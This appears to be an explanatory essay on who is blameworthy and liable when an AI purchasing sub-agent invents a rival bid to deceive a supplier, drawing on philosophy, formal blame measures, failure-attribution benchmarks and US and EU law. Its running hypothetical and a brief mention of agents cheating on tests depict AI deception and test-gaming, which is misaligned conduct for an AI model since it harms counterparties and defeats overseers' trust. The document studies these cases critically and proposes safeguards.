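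In *On Artificial Moral Agency*, Semler (2025) argues that moral agency doesn't require phenomenal consciousness, or subjective experience. Semler defines moral agency by what an agent can do. The paper begins with an extraterrestrial who speaks English and lives among people, but whose inner workings nobody understands. Our intuitions about whether the visitor is a moral agent might mislead us, so we would need a list of relevant capacities to decide. Semler also distinguishes agents whose acts can be morally wrong from agents who can be responsible for them, so an agent could act wrongly without being blameworthy.

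Collins and Semler both deny that the negotiating sub-agent is blameworthy. Semler argues that existing AI systems, including language models, can't act intentionally because they lack mental states, and that they also lack moral understanding. The two would disagree about a future sub-agent that understood moral reasons but felt nothing. Collins could not accept it as a responsible agent, but Semler could, though not as one suited to every role in the moral community.

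### Four versions of the purchasing system

Who could be blameworthy depends on the negotiating sub-agent's intentions and stability. In each version below, the false bid costs the supplier $40,000. We assume that the company is a group agent that includes the manager and the AI components, and that the manager supplies its moral understanding and capacity for remorse.

| Negotiating sub-agent | Could the sub-agent be blameworthy? | Could the mixed group be blameworthy? |
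|---|---|---|
| Has intentions, stable | Possibly on List's view, if it can judge that lying is wrong; not for Collins or for Hakli and Mäkelä | Yes for Storrs-Fox and Collins, if a rule or check by a human could have prevented the lie |
| Has intentions, unstable | Probably not, because it responds too erratically to reasons | For the lie, if a human could have caught the message; otherwise perhaps for taking the risk |
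| No intentions, stable | No, on any of these theories | Yes for Storrs-Fox and Collins, but for carelessness and not for lying |
| No intentions, unstable | No, on any of these theories | Usually not, unless the group knew or should have known the risk |

In the first version, the sub-agent regularly invents bids to lower prices, whatever the wording of its task. If it is indifferent to moral reasons, it is exempt from blame. If it recognises that honesty matters and lies anyway, it might meet List's conditions, and whether it is blameworthy then depends on the objections from its engineered past and lack of feelings. The group's position is clearer because the sub-agent is stable. A few tests would show that it lies and whether an instruction to be honest stops it, so the manager can influence the negotiations from a distance by writing that instruction or refusing to use the sub-agent.

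In the second version, the sub-agent invents the bid to deceive, but would have told the truth if the orchestrator had phrased the task more politely. This instability matters to the group because an instruction that works once may fail the next time, so a human needs to supervise more closely, for example by checking every claim about a rival's price. Without such a check, the group may have been unable to prevent this lie, but it could still be blameworthy for letting an erratic sub-agent write to suppliers unsupervised. Hakli and Mäkelä would reject that verdict about a mixed group, but they could make the same criticism of the people who deployed it.

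The third version is the case of the undated quotation, except that the orchestrator drops the date every time. No component intends to mislead anyone, and under List's first condition, only an intentional agent can be blamed. The group can still be at fault, as the ferry company was, for a bad procedure that its members could have corrected. If the manager noticed that old quotations were producing savings and left the procedure alone, the fault would become harder to distinguish from deception, because the group would be using one part's mistake to get what it wanted.

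In the last version, a date goes missing once in several thousand purchases, for no reason that anyone can find. This is the closest of the four to List's spasm, since no belief or goal of the group caused the error. If the company checked its quotations with reasonable care, nobody is blameworthy and the supplier's loss is an accident. But if the company knew of the error and skipped an easy check, it would be blameworthy for skipping it.

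The first two rows of the table credit the sub-agent with more than some theorists would. On Semler's view, every existing sub-agent belongs in the last two. Storrs-Fox and Collins would withdraw their verdicts about the group in all four rows if the manager left the group or the approval procedure gave her no real influence. List might still find a group of AI agents responsible in some of those rows, if the group could make its own moral judgments.

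### What blaming the group could achieve

Altehenger and Menges argue that we have some reason to blame AI systems even if they aren't blameworthy, though other reasons may outweigh it. People use blame to change behaviour, start conversations about what went wrong, protest against the treatment of victims, and show others which rules they care about. Blame can also change a relationship, as when a customer stops relying on a product. Most of this works even if the target understands nothing, just as people still condemn slaveholders who died long ago. Altehenger and Menges doubt that blame can punish a system that feels nothing, but they don't think retribution is valuable anyway.

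The supplier can do all of this by blaming the sub-agent, but it can get more from blaming the company, such as an apology, which it may want. After the report on the infected blood scandal, the prime minister apologised on behalf of the state and the chief executive of NHS England on behalf of the health service, though others had made many of the mistakes. The packaging company's director could apologise in the same way. A company could also let its orchestrator write and send the apology. On Collins's view, this would express the company's remorse only if some human member felt remorse, and a supplier that received a perfectly worded apology within three seconds would have reason to wonder whether anyone did.

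The supplier also wants its $40,000 back. The sub-agent has no money, while the company has assets and can pay compensation or a fine. In his article on AI, List suggests that assets, guarantees or insurance could stand behind an AI system, so that the system or its legal representatives could pay. The company could pay for harms caused by its sub-agents under a similar arrangement without anyone deciding whether it was blameworthy. Blame adds the claim that the company did wrong and should have acted otherwise. (Whether the law would make it pay is a separate question.)

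Blaming a group can shield the individuals responsible. A director who says "the company failed" may be admitting something, or may be hiding that she chose the cheapest negotiator and ignored the warnings. Altehenger and Menges accept that blaming an AI system can also let a designer or a company off too easily. They reply that the reason to blame the system can be outweighed, and that sometimes no human is blameworthy. List holds that group responsibility adds to individual responsibility rather than replacing it.

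Studies of how people assign blame to AI and its users have produced mixed results. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (2026) reports that when a human and an AI system are jointly responsible for a failure, people shift responsibility onto the human. One of its examples is a bank's lending team that rejected qualified applicants from a protected group. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (2026), a study of mock jurors, reviews other experiments. In one, based on publicised AI failures, participants who read about a moral violation attributed more wrongness to the AI but not to the organisation, the programmers or the users. In another, participants blamed a human, a group agent and an AI-driven robot to similar degrees. These studies describe how people assign blame, which may differ from who deserves it.

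They do suggest that a shield can sometimes be fair. Madeleine Elish uses the phrase "moral crumple zone" for cases where the nearest human operator takes too much of the responsibility for an automated system. The packaging manager could easily end up in this position because she signed the contract. Blaming the company could direct attention to whoever gave her a 10% target without access to the messages.

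Blaming the group may do the most good by changing how people build it. List proposes licensing powerful organisations in high-stakes settings only if they can show they have procedures that make them fit to be held responsible. He would also allow fines, restrictions and bans when they do wrong. Storrs-Fox wants regulators to pay attention to the positions humans hold in mixed groups, and suggests that AI agents should, as far as possible, act only as members of such groups. Combining these proposals, a regulator might license the packaging company only if it shows that a person can see claims about rival bids before they reach a supplier and has time to check them against the file. An inspector could test this by planting a false bid and seeing whether anyone stops it.

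## How is blame divided among the people involved?

Suppose the inspector's planted bid gets through to the supplier. The company has failed the test, but we still don't know which people should have acted differently. The manager set the target, a director approved the system, and engineers at two or more vendors built its parts. All of them contributed to the failure, and each can argue that someone else contributed more.

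In a 1980 article about public officials, the political theorist Dennis Thompson named the problem of many hands, in which so many people shape a government's decisions that it is hard, even in principle, to say who is morally responsible for the result. Porter and colleagues call AI a worse case of the same problem. Part of the difficulty is finding out who did what. Better records would help with that, but even a perfect record might show only that ten people each made a small, excusable mistake.

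### Two arguments for a responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that machines that learn create a gap in responsibility. We usually hold makers or users responsible for a machine because they can control it, or at least predict what it will do. If the machine changes its behaviour by learning, they may be unable to do either, and Matthias thought it would then be unjust to blame them. He also thought some tasks were too complicated to manage without such machines, so he did not conclude that people should stop using them.

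Robert Sparrow argued in 2007 that nobody could fairly be held responsible for some killings by autonomous weapons. He imagined a weapon that chooses to bomb soldiers who are trying to surrender. The programmers may have warned the army that the weapon could attack the wrong targets, the officer who sent it out did not choose this target, and a machine that cannot suffer cannot be punished. Sparrow held that a war can be fought justly only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths, and he concluded that armies should not use such weapons.

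The invented bid seems to fit the same pattern. The vendor's terms may say that the negotiating sub-agent can make false statements, the manager did not choose the sub-agent's methods, and blaming the sub-agent looks pointless. Both arguments assume that something has gone wrong if nobody can answer for the lie.

### Nobody, or somebody earlier

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks argue that the usual definition of a responsibility gap, a case where blame is fitting but nobody can be blamed, contradicts itself. They reason that if blame is fitting, there is a reason to blame someone. There can be a reason to do something only if it is possible, so they conclude that whenever blame is fitting, someone can be blamed.

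A defender of responsibility gaps could stop using the word "fitting" and say that some harms call for an answer that nobody can give. The dispute would then be about why those harms call for an answer. Sparrow points out that a human who had done what the weapon did would be charged with war crimes. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks reply that a machine without moral agency should be compared to a young child, not an adult. If a four-year-old had told the supplier about a cheaper offer, we would not blame the child, but we would want to know who had let the child negotiate.

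Veluwenkamp and Hindriks call blame indirect when it traces back to an earlier choice. A drunk driver is to blame for an earlier choice of his own, but the choice can also be someone else's, as when one person sabotages another's car. In their factory example, a machine injures a worker because the safety officers never installed a safeguard. The staff running the machine have an excuse, since the safeguard was not their job, so the safety officers are indirectly to blame. Designers, manufacturers and regulators can be to blame in the same way when an AI agent causes harm, although they are usually nowhere near the accident.

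Someone who uses an agent to avoid blame is also indirectly to blame. If a director installs the purchasing system hoping it will lie and leave nobody to blame, she is blameworthy for that plan. Under the proposal, then, any harm is an accident unless somebody made a blameworthy choice at some point.

### Closing the control gap

On this view, the real fault in the purchasing system is a control gap. The negotiating sub-agent can affect suppliers, but it doesn't respond to moral reasons as it should, or even behave as if it did. According to Veluwenkamp and Hindriks, an agent has a control gap if it exposes others to a morally unacceptable risk. A sober driver who crashes because the sun blinds her may do as much damage as a drunk one, but the risk she posed was acceptable. The acceptable risk may be lower for machines than for people, because we forgive people for some weaknesses that engineers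 could have left out of a machine.

The people who build and deploy an agent have a duty to prevent such gaps, and they can fail in it before anything goes wrong. A vendor that knowingly sells a sub-agent with an unacceptable tendency to lie is already to blame for that. If the sub-agent then lies to a supplier, the vendor is indirectly to blame for the lie as well. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks give four ways to close a control gap, which would look like this in the packaging case:

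- The vendor could make the sub-agent a full moral agent, which would refuse to invent a bid because lying is wrong. Nobody has shown how to do this.
- The company could give the manager meaningful control, by showing her each claim about a rival while she can still stop it. Inside a company, this also means arranging people's roles so that information reaches whoever needs it.
- Engineers could add safety barriers. A filter could block any bid that is not on file, and a cooling-off period could let the supplier cancel if a false claim got through anyway.
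- Regulators or an industry body could restrict where such agents work, for example by requiring a certificate before they negotiate large contracts.

The first two give the system more moral control, or a better imitation of it. The barriers and restrictions reduce the risk, so the system needs less moral control. A company can build a filter for false bids without a theory of machine morality, so it is hard to excuse a company that could have installed one cheaply and didn't.

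### Harm that nobody could foresee

Matthias was most concerned with behaviour that nobody could predict, and it may seem that nobody is even indirectly to blame for it. Suppose one vendor's orchestrator lists price forecasts under "current offers", and another vendor's negotiating sub-agent quotes anything under that heading as a bid. Both passed their own tests, but nobody had tested them together because the orchestrator chose the sub-agent during the task. No engineer at either vendor could have predicted this false bid.

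But the company could have foreseen the general risk of an untested combination, so it may be to blame for letting the orchestrator choose any vendor and send messages without a check.

Indirect blame doesn't cover every such case. If the company had tested the combinations and checked every claim about a rival, but still misled a supplier in a way that no reasonable test would have revealed, nobody would have known or been in a position to know better. Nobody would then be blameworthy under Veluwenkamp and Hindriks' conditions. They accept this and call it an accident. Matthias would call it a gap, but he could agree with them about whether each person involved was to blame.

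Their account is less clear about whether such a system has a control gap. They say that a gap in an artificial agent results from a failure by the people behind it. If a sub-agent poses a serious risk that nobody could have detected, either it has a gap even though nobody failed, or it has no gap until someone could detect the risk. The first option seems better, because the sub-agent is equally dangerous whether or not anyone can detect the risk.

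Blame can also be too small for the harm. A team can foresee that its agents might cheat on a test without foreseeing that they might attack another company. We can blame the team for running a known risk, but perhaps not as much as we would blame someone who planned the attack. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks mention a version of the responsibility gap that comes in degrees, where the available blame falls short of the severity of the event. Their reply about accidents also applies here, because a terrible result doesn't prove that anyone did something equally terrible.

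### The nearest human

The person closest to a failure can get more blame than they deserve. Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. The person blamed likewise protects the reputation of the technology and its makers. One of Elish's cases is the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island. A valve stuck open, but an indicator light led the operators to believe it had closed, and much of the early blame fell on them.

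The supplier has met the packaging manager, who signed the contract, but not the engineer who decided not to build a filter. A company could even add an approval button mainly so that it can blame whoever presses it. Porter and colleagues give a similar example of an unachievable duty, in which a person has to take over an autonomous vehicle instantly.

We can judge whether she is a crumple zone by asking what she could have done with the information and time she had. If she saw only a reasonable price and a favourable vote, blaming her for the lie would be unfair. But being the nearest human does not by itself excuse her. If the supplier had written to her, "We can't match your other offer, but we'll try", and she knew there was no other offer, she could have stopped the purchase.

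### Measuring a contribution

We might hope to replace such judgments with a number. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, define a degree of responsibility for an outcome. Someone who did not cause the outcome scores 0. Someone who did scores

1/(k + 1)

where k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on that person's act alone. If a candidate wins by 6 votes to 5, each winning vote is decisive, so k is 0 and the score is 1. If she wins 11–0, five other voters would have to switch before one vote became decisive, so each vote scores 1/6.

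In the reviewers' split vote, two of the three accepted each condition for signing the contract, making four accepting votes in total. Each of the four scores 1, because changing any one of them would have stopped the recommendation. Two of them came from reviewers B and C, who both opposed signing. If all three reviewers had accepted both conditions, each vote would score 1/2, because one other vote would have had to change before it became decisive. A reviewer who opposed signing therefore scores higher in the split vote than an enthusiastic supporter would in a unanimous one.

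The formula's scores make sense as a measure of causation but would be absurd as a measure of blame, because the formula depends on how the votes combined and leaves out what the reviewers knew or wanted. Chockler and Halpern say that it deliberately omits intentions and alternative actions, both of which moral judgments need. The scores also aren't shares of a whole. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) notes that they do not behave like probabilities, and the scores for the four deciding votes add up to 4. Chockler (2016), in *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond*, reports that the measure broadly matches how people allocate responsibility.

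Chockler and Halpern use a separate measure, degree of blame, to account for what a person knows. It is the degree of responsibility the person should have expected to have before acting. In their example, ten marksmen shoot a prisoner, but only one has live bullets and none of them knows which. The marksman with live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10. Likewise, if one negotiation in 200 contains a false claim and the manager knows only this rate, her degree of blame for signing any one contract is 1/200, even if that contract turns out to be based on a false claim.

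### Adding alternatives and their cost

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, add what the person could have done instead, and at what cost. For each alternative, they calculate

d × (N − c) / N

Here d is how much more likely the harm was under the actual choice than under the alternative, and c is the extra cost of the alternative, or 0 if it cost no more. N is a number larger than any of the costs, and a larger N makes cost matter less. A person's blameworthiness is the highest score among the alternatives.

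Suppose a competent buyer would see a 20% chance that a false claim lay behind the supplier's sudden price cut, and reading the messages would have reduced the chance of the resulting harm to 2%. Then d is 0.20 − 0.02, or 0.18. With N set at 10 hours, a manager who could have read the messages in one hour scores 0.18 × 9/10, or 0.162. If she would have needed nine hours, she scores 0.18 × 1/10, or 0.018. Her employer could have spared her the nine hours by having the system list every claim about a rival.

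A person can be judged by probabilities she did not have in mind. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe a doctor who gives a patient a harmful drug because he is too lazy to read the warnings. They would judge him by the probabilities he would have had if he had read them. A manager who ignored the vendor's warnings would be judged the same way.

Even with Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's blameworthiness score, someone still has to decide whether an act was justified. In the trolley problem, a man can divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. Most people think he is allowed to do this, yet by their definition he is fully blameworthy for the one death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore define intention separately and treat causation, blameworthiness and intention as components of moral responsibility.

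The blame scores of a group's members can also add up to much less than the group's own score, which Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner find disconcerting. Suppose a fishing community will destroy its stocks if more than a couple of its members overfish, and each member reasonably expects the others to overfish. One person's restraint would then make almost no difference, so each member's score is low. But if we treat the community as one agent, its score is close to 1, because together its members could have saved the fish.

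*Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (2019) divides the group's score using the Shapley value, a method from economics for sharing joint gains or costs. Each member's share is the average of what they add across every order in which the members could join the group. Suppose the vendor and the company each hold half the records needed to catch a false bid. Neither could reduce the risk alone, but together they could reduce it by 0.2. Whoever joins second adds the whole 0.2, so each gets an average of 0.1. Unlike the degrees of responsibility, these shares add up to the total. But to use the method, we must already know the group's score and who belongs in the group.

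### When nobody could guarantee a good result

Under a stricter approach, a participant is responsible for a harm if they could have prevented it whatever the others did. Jiang and Naumov call this counterfactual responsibility in *Higher-Order Responsibility* (2025). They define a responsibility gap as a set of outcomes in which a rule has been broken and nobody had a strategy that would have guaranteed compliance. The definition does not depend on whether the participants are moral agents or what they intended.

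In one example, two factories stand beside a river, where 15 kg of a pollutant will kill the fish. If each factory has 10 kg and both dump it, both are counterfactually responsible, because either could have saved the fish by holding back. If each has 20 kg and they decide at the same time, neither can guarantee that the fish survive, so nobody is counterfactually responsible whenever the fish die.

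The order of decisions can narrow this gap. If factory A decides first and B can see what it did, B is responsible whenever A holds back and B dumps. The gap remains when A dumps, because B can no longer save the fish, and A could not have guaranteed their survival by holding back, since B might have dumped anyway. But holding back would have guaranteed that B was responsible if the fish died. Jiang and Naumov therefore call A second-order responsible, meaning that it is responsible for the fact that nobody is responsible for the deaths.

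Jiang and Naumov also give a more everyday example. A conference reviewer who doesn't review an assigned paper is responsible for the missing review. If nobody was assigned to review it, the chair of the committee is second-order responsible. If the chair is ill and nobody has taken over, nobody is second-order responsible either, and we would have to look for someone responsible for that gap. They prove that when n agents each act once, in sequence, this search always finds someone responsible at some order no higher than n.

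The packaging case can resemble either version of the river example. If a filter at the vendor and a check at the company would each have stopped the lie, both parties are responsible, like the factories with 10 kg. If two vendors' sub-agents write to the supplier and either could deceive it, neither vendor can guarantee honest talks. The company could then be second-order responsible for choosing an arrangement in which no one could be held accountable for a lie.

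Counterfactual responsibility can be too lenient, however. If both factories have 20 kg and B dumps after seeing A do so, B is not responsible at any order, because the fish were going to die anyway. Chockler and Halpern's formula gives each factory a score of 1/2, which seems closer to the truth. Counterfactual responsibility also requires that an agent could have guaranteed prevention, and few real safeguards offer that guarantee. The proof that someone is always responsible is less reassuring when some of the n agents are AI components, because the responsible agent may be a sub-agent that we can't sensibly blame.

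Avoiding gaps in group votes can have drawbacks. Jiang and Naumov cite a result by Braham and van Hees, who ask only whether a person took the action most likely to prevent the outcome. They show that votes like the reviewers' can avoid both gaps and "fragmentation" only if one member decides everything. Fragmentation means, roughly, that different people are responsible for different features of the result. The packaging company could use a single reviewer to make responsibility clear, but it would lose whatever protection the other two provided.

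### Tracing a failure through the logs

All these measures depend on knowing what happened. In a real chain, someone has to reconstruct that from logs that may contain hundreds of steps. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) points out that an ordinary program may report an error where it fails, whereas an agent can fail without reporting one, and a bad early decision may become visible only many steps later.

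*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, the first benchmark for attributing failures to agents. It has 184 annotated failures from 127 multi-agent systems given practical questions to answer. For each failure, three experts looked for the decisive error, defined as the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned failure into success. Each expert spent 23 to 31 hours on the logs and was unsure about 15–30% of their first judgments. Often several agents had made mistakes, and the experts had to decide which mistake was the most serious.

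Language models were much worse at finding the exact step that caused a failure than at naming the agent responsible. The best method for naming the agent was right 53.5% of the time, and the best for finding the step 14.2%. On logs from Magentic-One, a carefully designed system with five agents, no method found the right step in more than about 9% of cases.

Results have since improved. Luo, Ling and Fang (2026), in *CoLFA*, select the steps that contributed to the final answer by following recurring pieces of text and handoffs between agents. On Who&When, their method identified the right agent in up to 69.57% of cases and the right step in up to 46.74%, depending on the model. Newer models account for some of the gain. When Luo and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 5.5 the whole log instead, it scored 65.76% for the agent and 28.26% for the step. They also gave the models the correct answer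 to each task, while Zhang and colleagues averaged results with and without it, so the two sets of figures are not strictly comparable.

Failures in longer logs remain difficult to trace. On LongRCA, a benchmark of 1,140 failures that average 156 steps, no method that Luo and colleagues tested found the exact step in more than 23.60% of cases or the responsible role in more than 54.21%. The models were not given the correct answers in these tests. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also found that every method it compared identified the responsible agent more often than the exact step.

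Some of the difficulty may come from the labels. In *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), at least two of three annotators agreed on the critical error in 98.2% of failures on one set of tasks and 91.9% on a set of programming tasks. That suggests people can often agree, although two out of three is a fairly weak test. Who&When Pro, a larger benchmark that *ReCast* (2026) describes, avoids the problem by inserting a known error into a successful run and keeping the run only if it then fails. This produced 12,326 failures with a known cause. But real failures don't always have one cause, and the inserted errors may be easier or harder to find than natural ones.

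These tools have a more basic limitation for assigning blame. They identify why a task failed, but the negotiating sub-agent succeeded at its task of getting a lower price. A tool would find nothing to explain unless someone set it to count deceiving the supplier as a failure. Choosing the earliest decisive error is also a convention. If an order to use only real bids would have prevented the lie, the tool might name the orchestrator that omitted the order, although the sub-agent wrote the false message. Even a perfect answer would name only an AI component and a step, and the company could start from there to find out who built, chose or instructed that component.

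### Who is to blame for the invented bid?

On the facts we have, the manager deserves little blame. She asked for a saving, and nobody had shown her the sub-agent's messages or told her that it might lie. She deserves more blame if she guessed that meeting the target would require deception and preferred not to ask. She also deserves more if a competent buyer would have asked about the sudden price cut and she could have got an answer in reasonable time.

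Her employer is easier to blame. It decided that one person would sign the contracts without seeing the negotiations, and it could have tested the whole system or blocked unverified bids for much less than the $40,000 the supplier lost. Within the company, blame belongs to whoever had the authority and information to add such a check, perhaps a director or the head of purchasing.

The vendor of the negotiating sub-agent is to blame if it knew, or could have found out with ordinary testing, that its product invents bids, and neither fixed the problem nor warned its customers. An instruction to use "any available argument" would increase the vendor's blame. A warning in the small print excuses the vendor less if a filter would have been cheap. The firm that built the orchestrator is in a similar position if its product tends to drop customers' limits on how to negotiate, or uses outside sub-agents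 without recording which ones.

The table shows who is mainly to blame as the facts change. In each row, the company has deployed the sub-agent and the supplier has lost the same amount.

| What happened before the lie | Manager | Deploying company | Vendor of the negotiating sub-agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vendor's tests showed invented bids, and it hid them | None | Little, if it tested the system with reasonable care | Most, for selling a product with a known fault |
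| The vendor gave a clear warning, but a director skipped the checks to save money | None, unless she knew | Most, for using the system unchecked | Little, unless it could have fixed the fault easily |
| The manager learned of the false bid and signed anyway | Most, for knowingly profiting from the lie | Some, if it rewards savings and discourages questions | Depends on its testing and warnings |
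| Everyone took reasonable care, and no reasonable test would have revealed the fault | None | None | None |

"Most" here doesn't mean a percentage. If the vendor hid its tests and a director also ignored a separate warning from her own engineers, both could be seriously to blame, and neither would become less so because of the other. Blame differs in this from the $40,000, which the supplier should recover only once. (How the law divides the cost is a separate matter.)

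The last row also stops applying once the supplier complains, because the company and the vendor then know what the sub-agent can do. If they leave the same system running for another month and it deceives a second supplier, they can't call that an accident.

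## Who is liable when a sub-agent causes harm?

When the supplier complains, it will probably care more about getting its $40,000 back than about who deserves blame. It can't get the money from the sub-agent, so it needs a person or company that a court can order to pay. Courts have long made owners pay for harm caused by their dogs and machines, without having to decide whether the dog or machine could itself be liable.

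The word "agent" causes some confusion here because, in law, an agent is someone who agrees to act on behalf of another party, the principal, and under that party's control. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), a law firm's guide for businesses, explains that a computer program is not an agent in this sense under the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American case law. The program is an instrument of whoever uses it. On this view, the false bid is the company's own statement to the supplier, as a wrong figure on its website would be.

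In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held the airline liable for wrong information given by its chatbot. Jake Moffatt had asked the chatbot about reduced fares after a death in his family, and it told him he could claim the reduction after his trip. Air Canada's policy did not allow this. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected that argument, found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages. The case was a small claim, and the ruling does not bind other courts. It also involved only one chatbot, on one company's website, and a customer who was entitled to expect accurate information.

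### Whose words were they?

Agency law decides when one party's words and acts count as another's. To use it, the supplier must prove that the message was false, that the supplier lowered its price because of the message, and that the company is responsible for the message's content.

A company can become answerable for an AI agent's acts through actual or apparent authority, according to a guide to AI agents on the legal news site Mondaq. It gives actual authority when it tells an agent to do something, or repeatedly lets it do the same thing without objecting. The manager gave the system authority to negotiate, but not to invent bids. She might have given it that authority too if she had seen earlier bluffs in the logs and let them continue. Apparent authority depends on what the company led the supplier to believe. If the company wrote, "Our purchasing system will agree the price with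 you", the supplier could reasonably take a message about rival bids as the company's own, without having to find out which vendor's software wrote it.

A principal ratifies an unauthorised act by knowingly accepting its benefits. The manager did not ratify the lie by signing, because she didn't know about it. But if the company keeps the low price after the supplier has shown it the false message, it may have ratified the lie.

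The supplier also needs a legal wrong or some other ground for getting its money back. Fraud is hard to establish here because it requires a particular state of mind. But under general American contract law, a party can usually cancel a contract it made in reliance on an important false statement, even if the other side made the statement innocently. If the supplier has already delivered the boxes, it could then ask for their fair value, which might recover much of its loss.

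Vicarious liability fits the case less well. It usually covers what employees do in the course of their work, and whether someone is an employee depends largely on whether the employer has the right to control how they work, even if it never uses that right. The sub-agent can't be an employee. Its vendor looks more like an independent contractor, which chooses its own methods, and clients usually aren't liable for a contractor's wrongs. The supplier is therefore better off arguing that the false bid was the company's own statement.

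A principal can be vicariously liable for actions it did not authorise. A delivery firm is liable when its driver speeds through a junction and hits someone, even if the firm had forbidden speeding. Srinivasan therefore overstates the requirement in arguing that the principal must have authorised the agent's specific actions, and that the chain of authority breaks when an orchestrator hires another company's sub-agent by itself.

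Agency law also lets an agent appoint a subagent if the principal has allowed it, and the principal need not know who the subagent is. A company that lets its orchestrator use outside negotiators has arguably given this kind of general permission. If the orchestrator used a vendor that the company had blocked, nobody would have authorised the choice. The supplier could still rely on apparent authority, because the messages came through the company's usual channel.

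The other half of the rule, that a human agent who appoints a subagent is responsible to the principal for the subagent's work, is harder to apply. An orchestrator can't be held responsible, and its developer never agreed to take responsibility for negotiators it had not heard of. The chain of agents therefore causes more trouble for the company, which wants to pass the loss on, than for the supplier.

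### A vendor as the customer's agent

A vendor can also be the legal agent of its customers. *Mobley v. Workday*, a case in the federal court in San Francisco, concerns how far this principle extends. Derek Mobley says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that screened applicants with Workday's software, and got none of them. One rejection arrived less than an hour after he applied at 12:55 a.m. He claims the software discriminates by race, age and disability, and Workday replied that it only sells software.

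In *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California let the case against Workday continue on the theory that the company itself, rather than its software, may be the employers' agent. American laws against job discrimination define "employer" to include an employer's agents. The employers had handed over the job of rejecting some applicants and advancing others, and Lin held that it made no difference whether a person or a program did it.

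She also raised the hypothetical case of a vendor that secretly builds a tool to screen out everyone who attended a historically Black college. Employers who used the tool without knowing this would not be liable for intentional discrimination, so if the vendor weren't liable as their agent, it seemed that nobody would be.

The packaging supplier can't simply rely on this ruling, because it depends on the wording of employment laws. The ruling is also provisional, and no court has yet decided whether Workday's software discriminated against anyone. In May 2025, Lin allowed people with similar age discrimination claims to join the case, and more than 15,000 did. In June 2026, she refused most of Workday's request to dismiss new claims under Californian law, but Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire* stresses that this was not a final ruling on the merits. On 10 November 2026, Workday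 asked her to break up the group and to refuse a wider class action that could include millions of applicants. Two days later, Infobae's *Demandan a Workday por presunta discriminación de su software de IA* (2026) reported that she had not yet ruled on the group and planned a hearing on the class action in March.

Workday is trying to block a class action over AI hiring with arguments that would be familiar to anyone who runs a delegation chain. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), a report on a little-known news site, Workday argues that two different companies built the three disputed features and trained them on different data, and that each customer had to switch them on. If the judge accepts that these differences matter, applicants may have to show individually which feature scored them, which few of them could find out.

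### Who was careless?

In a negligence claim, the supplier must prove that a defendant owed it a duty of care, breached that duty and so caused its loss. The supplier could argue that the company chose a poor vendor, skipped testing or let messages go out unchecked. The harm must also be of a kind that a reasonable company in its position could have foreseen, and a company that had read about invented bids in the vendor's documentation could hardly deny that. According to the guide on Mondaq, the standard of care is likely to rise quickly as good practice develops, so supervision that counts as reasonable today may be negligent in a few years.

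Proving a duty of care is a bigger problem for the supplier. American courts often reject negligence claims for purely financial losses, and they expect businesses to look after themselves in a negotiation. They allow some claims against people who carelessly give others false information to rely on in business, but a court might not extend this exception to an opponent in price talks. A duty would be easy to prove if the harm were a physical injury, such as a sub-agent running a warehouse dropping a pallet on the supplier's driver.

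The vendors are harder to sue than the company because they never dealt with the supplier. Steep (2026) writes in *Unlimited Liability* that American law generally doesn't make AI vendors automatically liable for incorrect outputs, and that there is no settled rule for dividing liability among developers, software vendors, deploying companies and employees.

California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law doesn't by itself make anyone liable. Defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability, and present evidence that someone else was at fault, according to the text in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*.

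Srinivasan objects that when three companies' systems interact, AB 316 doesn't specify which of them loses the defence. All three seem to lose it, because the wording covers every defendant that developed, modified or used the AI in question. But each company can still blame the other two, and how much that hurts the supplier depends on how the law divides the loss.

Suppose a court finds the company 50% at fault, the negotiating sub-agent's vendor 30% and the orchestrator's developer 20%. If each pays only its own share and the vendor is bankrupt, the supplier gets $28,000 of its $40,000 loss. Under joint and several liability, the supplier can collect the full amount from any one of the three, and whoever pays has to recover the others' shares from them. California generally keeps this rule for financial losses. A supplier there must still prove that the defendant it sues was partly at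 fault, but it doesn't bear the risk that another defendant can't pay.

### Was the product defective?

In at least some cases, a product liability claim doesn't require proof of carelessness. An American claimant might argue that the sub-agent's design was defective because a safer one was feasible, such as a version with a filter for unverified bids, or that the vendor failed to warn of the danger. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal court in Florida let product liability claims against a chatbot company go forward. But American courts generally don't allow such claims for purely financial losses, so the packaging supplier's claim would probably fail.

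Suppose a family asks a household assistant to free up storage space, and the assistant's orchestrator passes the task to another vendor's sub-agent, which deletes ten years of photographs. In the European Union, the revised Product Liability Directive covers this kind of loss. According to The Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026), software counts as a product even when a company supplies it over the internet, and damage includes the destruction of data that people don't use professionally. The family must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage they suffered. The directive wouldn't help the packaging supplier, because only natural persons can claim and it doesn't cover the loss from a lower price.

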